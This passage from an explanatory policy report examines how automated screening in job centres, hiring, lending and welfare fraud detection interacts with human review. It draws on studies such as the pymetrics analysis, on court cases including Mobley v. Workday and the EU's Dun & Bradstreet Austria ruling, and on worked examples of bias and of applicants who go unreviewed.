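Time is the weakest condition in the table, because a compulsory interview guarantees that the counsellor meets the jobseeker but not that the meeting is long enough to uncover a mistake. The authority's original complaint was about the length of appointments.

According to the SCHUFA judgment, which the Verwaltungsgerichtshof quotes at length, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's principles, including lawfulness. If so, the lack of any sign that counsellors would defer to the algorithm seems a weak basis for concluding that they would decide for themselves. The AMS should have had to show that they would.

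The AMS can fairly reply that the ban prevented it from collecting that evidence, and that no agency could introduce a tool if it first had to prove how its whole staff would use it. This is a reason to accept written rules as enough for a limited trial, and to require records from the trial before any wider use. A pilot of AMAS began at the end of 2018, but its records presumably disappeared with everything else in 2020.

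A trial could also test reviewers directly. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests giving them some misleading results to see whether they notice. Airport security already does something similar, as the EDPS explains, by projecting images of fictional threats into X-ray scans and telling operators straight away whether they caught them.

Suppose Ana's city plants 50 wrong recommendations among its 2,000 files, and caseworkers catch 15 of them, or 30 per cent. With so few planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 per cent. The city would have to correct the 35 errors they missed before sending any letters. It would also have to reassure staff about the purpose of the test, because the Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question a tool openly.

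### Good review for some applicants and none for others

AMAS suits this kind of analysis because every jobseeker was supposed to meet a counsellor. If the AMS had instead saved money by interviewing only people in the medium group, who were to receive the most support, it could have kept the same training, explanations and protected corrections, and each interview could have met all six conditions. But a jobseeker whom the model had wrongly placed in the low group would have had no counsellor to move them to the right group.

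Even if the caseworkers in Ana's city met every condition and caught every planted error, the city would learn nothing from those results about the 8,000 households below the cut-off, including the 300 that deserved a grant.

The Dutch draft proposes adding some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select to the cases reviewers see, so that reviewers cannot blindly trust its output. If the city added 100 files from below the cut-off, each file there would have a 1-in-80 chance of being read, and caseworkers could expect to find about four of the 300. This would keep caseworkers alert and give the city a rough idea of how many households the tool misses, but nearly all the households below the cut-off would still have no reviewer.

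Whether this matters depends on what happens to the people the tool leaves out. In advice on risk selection, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) concluded that Dutch public bodies do not need a specific law to use software to choose cases for meaningful human review, provided they have first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination. According to a parliamentary answer published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the tax, benefits and customs authorities may use the selection only to judge whether to make enquiries or take other action, and the person may face consequences only after an official has handled the case.

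That arrangement can protect everyone a fraud check might harm, because the people the software does not select are left alone. If Ana's city followed the same procedure, it would protect only the households the software selected. The others would be refused because the software had not sent their files to an official.

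## Hiring: applicants the software does not recommend

Many job applicants are assessed only by software. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and Accenture estimating that over 90 per cent of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. The tools differ in what they measure and how strictly they exclude applicants.

### How hiring tools sift

Knock-out questions are the simplest kind of screening. Applicants answer a question on the form, such as whether they have a driving licence, and the software rejects anyone who answers no. Somebody at the company wrote the question and can explain why it matters.

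CV-ranking software scores how well an application fits the job. Workday, a large American supplier of personnel software, has one feature that compares a CV with the job advertisement and another that measures how closely an application matches the job. A third, Fetch, finds past applicants whom recruiters might want to approach, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Bot Mutiny's report on the company's court filings.

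Other vendors ask applicants to play online games or to answer interview questions on video, sometimes with an AI interviewer. An applicant who never mentions handling angry customers in an automated interview may be bad at it or may not have thought to bring it up. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested software that could defer as well as advance or reject a candidate. In the final test, on 216 answers written by a language model, the fullest version made a recommendation on 85 per cent and deferred the rest. Its last check, for consistency between differently worded answers, held back 11 further recommendations, ten of which had agreed with the reference judgement. If 2,404 people applied for a job, deferring 15 per cent of them would leave staff with about 360 interviews to assess.

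Recruiters usually see the result as a label, such as "recommend" or "do not recommend", a traffic-light colour, or one of five tiers. Eightfold, another American vendor, labels some applicants "team player" or "introvert" before any person reviews them, according to the complaint summarised in Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

### The pymetrics study

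The best evidence on what such labels do across many employers comes from pymetrics, a vendor that scored people on how they played short online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

The company's 16 games were meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model recommended applicants who played enough like those employees to score above 0.5. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples.

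On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications. A position with the average of 2,404 applications would therefore have about 1,400 recommended applicants and 1,000 others. A recruiter who spent three minutes on each recommended applicant would need 70 hours to review them all, and would have little reason to start on the rest.

The researchers tested for racial disparities using a rule from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. A position shows "adverse impact" if a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant.

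Across all positions together, no racial group fell below four fifths. The models recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from White people and 52.5 per cent of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined each position separately, they got a different result:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
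| Share of the group who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Averaging across jobs can hide such gaps. Suppose a warehouse job and a finance job each attract equal numbers of Black and White applicants. The warehouse model recommends 72 per cent of the Black applicants and 60 per cent of the White ones, while the finance model recommends 38 and 50 per cent. Both groups average 55 per cent across the two jobs, but the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate in finance is 0.76, and the higher warehouse rate does not help Black applicants who want to work in finance.

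The disparities arose even though the games contain no names or schools and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Only 40 per cent of applicants stated their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 had done so, which they expect made them undercount disparities. Before they corrected for the number of positions tested, 17.6 per cent of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

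Adverse impact can start a legal inquiry but does not prove discrimination, because an employer may be able to show that its test serves a genuine business need. The researchers had no data on how well anyone would have done the job, so they could not tell whether the models measured anything useful.

### People whom every model turned down

The same records show how often one vendor's models rejected people for every position they applied to. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were not recommended for any. If each position had independently rejected half its applicants, the figure would have been about 6 per cent. Among those who applied to ten, 4 per cent were not recommended for any, compared with 0.1 per cent under the same assumption. The researchers compared the real figures with a benchmark that used each position's actual rejection rate, and the real figures were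 higher for every number of applications.

The 4 per cent amounts to about 21 people, because only 522 applicants in the records applied to exactly ten positions. About 84 per cent of applicants applied only once, and the data cannot show how they would have fared with other vendors.

Part of the cause is that pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year. Employers also sometimes shared a model. The researchers found 42 models used by more than one company, and an applicant rejected by one of these would get the same score from it at another company.

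For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. Rejections at different companies looked statistically independent, which the researchers take as a sign that the excess may be distinctive to centralised screening. But the experiment's designers had made the invented applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Weak candidates would receive more rejections than chance predicts even if every employer judged them separately, and the study could not measure that effect.

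For a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. When the simulated applicants applied only for jobs related to their real applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. A recommendation only put an applicant in the pool of applications that a recruiter might read.

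### Whether "do not recommend" meant rejection

Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as rejection because of the large volume of applications, although they never observed what employers did with these recommendations. They cite a shortlisting rate of 18 to 31 per cent for the bottom half of smaller rankings, a figure from *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, a 2026 study by Fabris, Rus and colleagues.

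The finding about people rejected everywhere depends heavily on the assumption. If recruiters at each employer gave unrecommended applicants an independent 18 per cent chance of being shortlisted anyway, the share of ten-time applicants whom every employer turned down would fall from 4 per cent to about 0.5 per cent (4% × 0.82¹⁰). With a 31 per cent chance, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

Such high chances are unlikely at a company that still has 1,400 recommended applications to read. But 2,404 applications is an average, and a recruiter with 80 could easily have read them all. So the study's assumption is most likely to hold for the busiest positions, which also account for most of the applications. The racial disparities in recommendations don't depend on this assumption, but their effect on who got an interview does.

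The data are also four years old or more, and they come from games. CV-ranking tools built on language models may behave quite differently.

### Identical CVs with different scores

Privacy International, a campaign group, tested two newer products in January and February 2026. The group's *Humanless Resources?* describes how its investigators created ten identical advertisements for a technologist and ten fictional candidates with the same CV, then sent one candidate to each advertisement. They did the same for a legal officer job.

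The products Manatal and Talenteria each gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the gaps were large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. The investigators also submitted CVs that ChatGPT wrote using the job description's wording. These scored higher than the human-written CVs, despite leaving out the names of the candidate's employers and universities.

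A test of two products with invented applicants cannot show how common the fault is, and Manatal describes its AI features as a beta version. But the candidates' CVs did not differ in the repeat test, so its result is hard to explain in another way. With Talenteria, an applicant near the cut-off might pass or fail by luck, even though the recruiter sees a score that looks like a measurement. pymetrics models had the opposite weakness. A given model always produced the same score from the same game results, so any mistake about a person stood until they could play again.

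The result for ChatGPT's CVs may mean that the tools favour CVs worded like the job advertisement. If so, an applicant who describes ten years of relevant work in their own words could rank below one who copies the advertisement.

### Would recruiters do better alone?

Employers can fairly say that they need some way to sift applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary of their pymetrics study, says that companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. Spending three minutes on each application in the pymetrics records would take about 210,000 hours. An employer without software might close the advertisement early or require a degree the job does not need, and either would also exclude good applicants.

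In a YouGov poll of 4,926 British adults in July 2026, 64 per cent called it unacceptable to filter job applications with AI, according to TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*. The article also quotes Maxine Bligh of the Recruitment and Employment Confederation, an industry body, who calls the tools "helpful, even essential" for huge volumes of applications but says that making the right decision still takes skill.

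Vendors also have a good point that human recruiters' judgements vary and are often biased. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reviews experiments in which otherwise identical CVs did better under a man's name or a White-sounding one. Research on a real recruitment platform found that people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4 to 19 per cent fewer messages from recruiters. In the experiment with invented applicants, recruiters discriminated against distinctively Black names for 7 per cent of positions. That figure is not directly comparable with the 10.6 per cent for pymetrics, because the experiment varied names on similar CVs while the pymetrics study compared groups of real people.

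Kaya and Bogers compared recruiters with software at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. The site hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from the recruiters. Since 2023, software has started each search by offering a list of 100 candidates, which recruiters may use or skip.

The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. The table gives the number of women contacted for every 100 men, adjusted as if equal numbers of women and men were available.

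| Method | Women per 100 men |
|---|---|
| Software's top candidates, if contacted automatically | 70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list first | 85 |
| Of these, contacted from the list | 79 |
| Of these, contacted after further searching | 88 |

Jobindex's recruiters improved on the software's list when choosing from it, and did better still when they then searched for themselves, but participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment mostly reproduced the bias in the recommendations. One likely reason for the difference is that Jobindex's recruiters had thousands of other CVs available and were expected to keep looking, so they could still contact a candidate missing from the list.

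It would be wrong to credit the list with the whole rise from 81 to 85. Recruiters chose when to use it, partly according to how difficult a vacancy seemed and which industry it was in, so the two sets of vacancies may differ. The ratios also compare women and men across all available CVs and do not adjust for qualifications, which means that some of the gap could reflect the mix of vacancies. Nor does Jobindex know who was hired. (Kaya works for the company.)

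The employers' case is strong enough to justify a first sift in high-volume hiring, but it gives less support for treating every low score as final. Reading 50 applications chosen at random from the 1,000 that pymetrics typically left unrecommended would take two and a half hours and give the employer some idea of whom it was losing.

### Workday and the question of who decides

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and says that every one rejected him. He sued Workday in February 2023. Several other applicants have since joined the suit, and they argue that Workday's tools disproportionately screen out Black people, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

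Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent, not that it was his prospective employer, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In July 2024, the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed on the agency argument, as Labor and Employment Law Insights reports. A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others, regardless of intent.

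The age claim has gone furthest. On 16 May, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) gave applicants over 40 preliminary permission to join a collective action. It held that Mobley had adequately alleged a single policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls this a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have since joined.

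In June 2026, the judge ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July, she refused to let the company immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated, or whether it determined anyone's rejection.

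On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the wider case as a class action. Their evidence includes rejections that arrived within hours of an application, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026). They also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so repeats old biases. Workday denies this.

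Workday replied on 10 November that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that employers choose which features to switch on, and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined the age claim. The hearing on both sides' requests is set for 9 March 2027.

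A rejection within hours suggests that nobody read the application closely, but either an AI score or a knock-out question written by the employer could have produced it that quickly.

Bot Mutiny recounts Workday's claim that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applications end in rejection anyway. Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Testing whether the features made a difference would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants with the features on and off.

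The lack of evidence about who was scored is a fair objection to a very large group claim. But that evidence is missing partly because applicants don't have the records and see only a rejection email.

Like SCHUFA, Workday said in its defence that its clients made the decisions. The US case depends on different questions, mainly whether Workday acted for the employers and whether its tools had an unequal effect. Employers might try to blame the software, but Connecticut has barred them from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

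### Eightfold and iTutorGroup

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that regulates companies supplying reports about people to lenders, employers and others. They say that Eightfold's scores are such reports, so their case largely doesn't depend on who makes the hiring decision. According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026), the plaintiffs complain that nobody told them a report would exist, asked their permission or let them dispute its contents before they were rejected.

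Eightfold's score reportedly covers matters such as "hireability", career progression and similarity to high-performing employees. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' case grows stronger as a tool moves from organising facts, such as job titles and dates, to judging a candidate's qualities. The FCRA covers reports used to evaluate someone for a job, so if the plaintiffs are right, its duties would apply even where a recruiter read every application carefully.

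In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company says that it makes software employers use internally to analyse information applicants themselves provide, and that it is not a consumer reporting agency. No ruling had been reported by early December.

Both disputes are far harder to resolve than the EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants as a result. iTutorGroup settled in 2023 for $365,000.

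The employer in that case had set an explicit age limit and the software applied it, so the claim needed no statistics about unequal effects and no theory of agency. The case settled and set no precedent, but the alleged conduct would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had sorted the forms by date of birth. The plaintiffs suing Workday have to show that a score with no age limit still disadvantages older people across hundreds of employers that set it up differently.

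### Employers who exempt themselves in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 was supposed to reveal such effects by requiring published bias audits. But each employer is the first to judge whether its own tool influences decisions enough to be covered.

Very few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, who found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that applicants are supposed to receive. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the other employers' silence. When an employer has no audit on its website, nobody can tell from the site whether it is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its recruiters keep enough discretion to put the tool outside the law.

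The city has done little to detect non-compliance. City officials reviewed 32 companies and identified one case, while a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, as Mills notes, but an employer that expects no inspection has more to fear from publishing an unflattering audit of its hiring software than from a fine.

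Even an employer that complies may reveal little. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from many employers in a single audit, and that its worked example appears to merge all the positions. An audit of pymetrics done that way would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, above the four-fifths threshold, and would not have shown that 82 positions fell below it.

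## Lending: scores, cut-offs and referral to an underwriter

Lenders commonly use software to decide the clear cases at both ends of the scale and refer the uncertain ones in the middle to an underwriter. Recruiters, by contrast, mostly read the applications that software rates highest.

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, draws on interviews about German lending and describes credit decisions as a traffic-light system. A credit bureau supplies a score, which the bank feeds into its own model of default risk. The bank grants the loan if the result is green, refuses it if red, and if yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who reviews it individually and makes the final decision.

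Customers deal with front-desk staff, who take the application, help people avoid mistakes on it and can see the score. They have no authority to change a clear result, just as the licensing clerk had no authority to accept a digital insurance card.

There are exceptions. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until a caseworker said to process their application manually. They got manual processing only because the adviser asked. Interviews like these show how the process works, but not how many applicants get each colour.

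Loan screening differs from hiring partly because a job goes to one applicant, so an employer has to compare the strongest candidates. A bank can lend to everyone it expects to repay, and gains little from having a person read the safest applications. In both processes, no person reviews the lowest-ranked applicants.

### Why lenders refer the middle

Take a bank that earns €500 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses €9,500 if the borrower defaults. If p is the probability of default, lending is profitable when:

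(1 − p) · 500 > p · 9,500, which means p < 0.05

The bank also employs an analyst who reads files and correctly identifies 80 per cent of the people who would repay and 80 per cent of those who would default. The table shows how much a review adds to the bank's expected profit, before subtracting the cost of the analyst's time.

| Default risk according to the score | Bank's choice without a review | Gain from a review |
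|---|---|---|
| 1% | Lend | €0 |
| 2% | Lend | €54 |
| 5% | Either | €285 |
| 10% | Refuse | €170 |
| 20% | Refuse | €0 |

At a default risk of 1 per cent, the analyst's doubts aren't reliable enough to justify turning a customer away. At 20 per cent, even a favourable opinion leaves a risk of about 6 per cent, which is still too high. In both cases the bank would follow the score whatever the analyst thought, so it saves money by not asking for the analyst's opinion.

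This calculation counts only the bank's gain, although 80 of every 100 people refused at a 20 per cent risk would have repaid. It also assumes that the score is accurate. If someone else's unpaid debt has ended up in an applicant's credit record, the true risk may be 2 per cent, but no analyst will notice the error because a red light means that no analyst opens the file.

### What happens after "refer"

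American mortgage lenders also run most applications through software, but a bad result has a different formal meaning. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures mortgages, mainly for people with small deposits or low credit scores. Its scorecard returns either "accept" or "refer". According to *TOTAL Scorecard*, a page from the US housing department (HUD), "accept" normally means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual review. "Refer" means that a specialist, called an underwriter, must judge whether the loan meets the required standards. Lenders may not accept or refuse an FHA loan solely because of the scorecard, so "refer" is not formally a refusal.

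*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compares software recommendations with lenders' decisions on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. The data cover the FHA's scorecard and the systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

| Software's result | Share of applications | Refused by the lender | Approved by the lender |
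|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 94% | About 7% | About 93% |
| Negative | 6% | About 60% | About 40% |

A negative result made refusal much more likely, but lenders still approved two in five of these applications. "Negative" means any result other than a recommendation to accept an eligible loan. This includes loans that broke a programme's limits, so the approval rate for "refer" results alone may be different.

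Lenders departed from the software's recommendation in about 9 per cent of all cases, mostly to the applicant's disadvantage. Roughly two thirds of the people they refused had received a positive recommendation. Sometimes the lender could not verify an applicant's income, or the property was worth less than expected. Lenders also impose stricter standards of their own, known as overlays. An overlay can be just a second cut-off, so a high override rate does not prove that anyone exercised judgement.

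No published figure seems to exist for how often lenders carry out the manual review. They report the software's result and their own decision, but not the review in between. An underwriter must have reviewed any FHA loan approved after a "refer" result, but a refused application may have had a thorough review or hardly any.

In 2019, the FHA changed its scorecard to send more high-risk loans to manual underwriting, which it expected to affect up to 50,000 mortgages. Lenders feared that some customers would be shut out, according to HousingWire's *FHA says as many as 50,000 mortgages will be affected*. Analysts cited in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA's Revised Policy* (2019) thought that many of the flagged loans would probably not get FHA backing. These reactions suggest that the industry did not expect referral to get many borrowers approved. But the flagged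 applications were weaker to begin with, so the analysts' prediction doesn't show that underwriters would have neglected them.

The 40 per cent approval rate also leaves out people who never applied. Loan officers usually check a prospective borrower's credit score first, and may discourage someone with a low one. In data from 2020, Bhutta and colleagues found that people with low scores were less likely to formally apply after a credit check.

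Human discretion changed the racial gap in refusals only slightly. Lenders refused Black applicants 9.1 percentage points more often than White applicants, while the gap in the software's negative results was 8.5 points. Among applicants with the same recommendation and similar recorded finances, lenders still refused Black applicants about 2 points more often. The researchers attribute at least part of this remaining gap to differences in risk that the data did not record.

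### Reasons for refusal under US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, apply whether a person or software makes the lending decision, so an applicant who is refused a loan does not need to prove that software made it. A lender generally has thirty days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

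The official commentary on Regulation B sets out which reasons a lender must give a refused applicant under the traffic-light design. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a person then refused the loan, the reasons must come from what that person considered. If the score fell in the uncertain middle and a person then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both.

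If Ben and Carla had applied for loans instead of jobs, both would therefore have a right to reasons, even if an employee of the lender had clicked "reject". The law would not entitle either of them to a fresh review by a person.

A lender's reasons for denying a loan are most useful to the applicant when the data are wrong. An applicant who learns that the lender counted an unpaid car loan can reply that she never had one. Someone denied because her credit history is "too short" has less to dispute. The reason may be true, but she can't tell from it whether the length of a credit history predicts repayment, or whether using it excludes one racial group far more often than another.

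People have challenged that kind of pattern under disparate-impact rules, which the federal government has just weakened. Regulation B had contained an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC, a consumer law organisation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, arguing that ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists two other main changes, to the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes. None of the three changes abolishes the duty to give reasons.

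The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued to overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Lenders have to follow the new version for now.

The amendment does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or state laws on disparate impact, a point KPMG (2026) attributes to the CFPB. A mortgage applicant may therefore have a claim that a credit card applicant lacks, unless the credit card applicant lives in a state with strict rules of its own. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with such rules. Federal agencies will probably give even mortgage applicants little help, because a 2025 executive order directed them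 to stop using disparate impact in enforcement.

### The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts how a phone company in Austria refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract, even though CK's credit score was good. The company relied on an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

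CK asked how the agency had assessed her, and the dispute reached the EU Court of Justice as case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the automated decision. A mathematical formula alone would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to show how much different personal data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have got the contract if she had lived longer at her address.

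An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling also disallowed an Austrian provision that generally exempted business secrets from such requests, as the privacy blog datenschutz notizen explains.

This right still depends on whether the score is only advisory. It applies to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which since the SCHUFA judgment include a score that another company relies on heavily. If an analyst had carefully considered CK's case before refusing her, she might have had no right to this explanation. An American lender would have to give her reasons whether or not an analyst had considered her case.

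Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to another credit agency on 28 May 2025. The agency had denied making automated decisions and said it held no specific score for the person who complained. During the case, it emerged that the agency had sent companies a score of 2.02 and a traffic-light rating meaning "very good creditworthiness". PPC Land reports that the agency never submitted its alleged trade secrets for examination, despite repeated requests. The court gave the agency four weeks to explain its scoring properly, more than six years after the original complaint.

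Legislators have moved more slowly. After the SCHUFA judgment, a first German bill was meant to give credit scoring a firmer legal basis, but it lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early in 2025.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive may matter more, because it lets consumers demand an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. National rules implementing it are due to apply from 20 November 2026. The wording covers a yellow case as well as a red one, so the lender still has this duty when an analyst is involved. The directive does not cover mortgages, and it is too early to know how thorough the reviews will be.

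### Whether loan officers improve on the score

A human review helps only if the reviewer can improve on the score. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 lenders, all suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. They all used a neural network, run by the company Credit2B, to score each customer and recommend a credit limit.

From 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders also had an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. Credit2B told them to use it to add their own expertise and private information. The other lenders saw only the recommendation, but some of them could still depart from it. The experiment therefore compared more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with automated ones.

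The lenders with the slider moved 18 per cent further from the recommendations than the comparison group did. They made many small cuts to some customers' credit and fewer but larger increases for others. They did not lend more overall.

Their adjustments reduced defaults in the limited sense of late payments. The share of current debt that became up to 30 days overdue fell by 13 per cent more than in the comparison group. Debts also became less likely to go to a collection agency.

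The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private companies with such accounts. Lenders with the slider had worse payment results where many suppliers competed for a customer. But their total orders grew much faster, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business.

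The random assignment makes this good evidence for trade credit, but the researchers followed payments for only two months, and a late payment is not necessarily a loss. Suppliers also deal with their customers regularly, while a bank's analyst may know an applicant only from the file. (Costello serves on Credit2B's advisory board.)

In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2 per cent higher profits and 6.8 per cent lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the human underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones. This casts doubt on the traffic-light design, which refers the harder cases to people.

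How much a loan officer adds to an AI model's recommendations may depend on what the officer knows. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses. They found that loan officers added more profit to the model's recommendations when they used more soft information, such as impressions from a conversation, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of automatically accepting them.

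A borderline score alone is therefore a weak reason to involve a person. It would make more sense to refer an application, whatever the colour of its light, when somebody can find out a relevant fact that the model lacks. For the parents on leave, that fact might be the date they return to work. An analyst who could judge such cases with 95 per cent accuracy, instead of 80, would add €285 to the bank's expected profit on an application with a 20 per cent default risk, where the earlier calculation showed no gain. But an applicant who gets a red light online may have no adviser to suggest manual processing.

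## Benefits: selection for investigation, support and refusal

Welfare offices use screening tools to choose whom to investigate for fraud, so many people on benefits hope that the software will overlook them, whereas loan applicants hope that it will approve them. Other tools influence whom a job centre helps, or when a health insurer stops paying for care. Errors harm different people in each case, and what a careful reviewer can correct also differs.

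| What the tool's output leads to | Who loses when it is wrong | What a careful reviewer can correct |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation | Honest people it selects | The finding, but not the investigation itself |
| An offer of support | People it places in a group that gets little | The placement, if someone reviews that group |
| An end or refusal of cover | Patients who still need the care | The refusal, if the review comes before the care stops |

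### When selection is the harm

Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 200 of them are cheating. A tool flags 1,000 claimants, including 120 of the cheats, so the other 880 are honest. Let f1 be the share of honest claimants whom the tool flags, and f2 the share of those whom an investigator then wrongly penalises:

share of honest claimants investigated = f1

share of honest claimants wrongly penalised = f1 · f2

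Here f1 is 880 out of 9,800, or about 9 per cent. If investigators wrongly penalise 5 per cent of the honest people they investigate, that is 44 people. Better investigators could reduce that number to zero, but 880 honest people would still have to find old bank statements, answer questions about their private lives and wait for a result.

Rotterdam ran a scheme of this kind between 2017 and 2021. Lighthouse Reports describes a model that used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments, to give every benefit recipient a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked recipients by score and referred people in the top 10 per cent for investigation, selecting an average of about 1,000 a year. Nobody reviewed the scores of people lower down the list, but they had no reason to want a review because they were not referred for investigation.

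A welfare office can reply that it has to check somebody. If it chose 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants by lottery, it would expect to catch 20 cheats and investigate 980 honest people, or 49 for each cheat. With the tool, it investigates about seven honest people for each cheat. That is a real advantage, but a tool can direct investigators to the same kinds of people year after year, whereas a lottery spreads the burden evenly.

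According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), the Dutch government's system for detecting abuse of student grants was more likely to select students from racialised groups and those in vocational education for investigation. An honest student in one of those groups was more likely to be investigated than an honest student outside them, even if every investigator was fair.

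### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities pay childcare benefit in advance and calculate the correct amount afterwards. In 2013 they introduced a risk classification model to find inaccurate applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, explains how the model worked.

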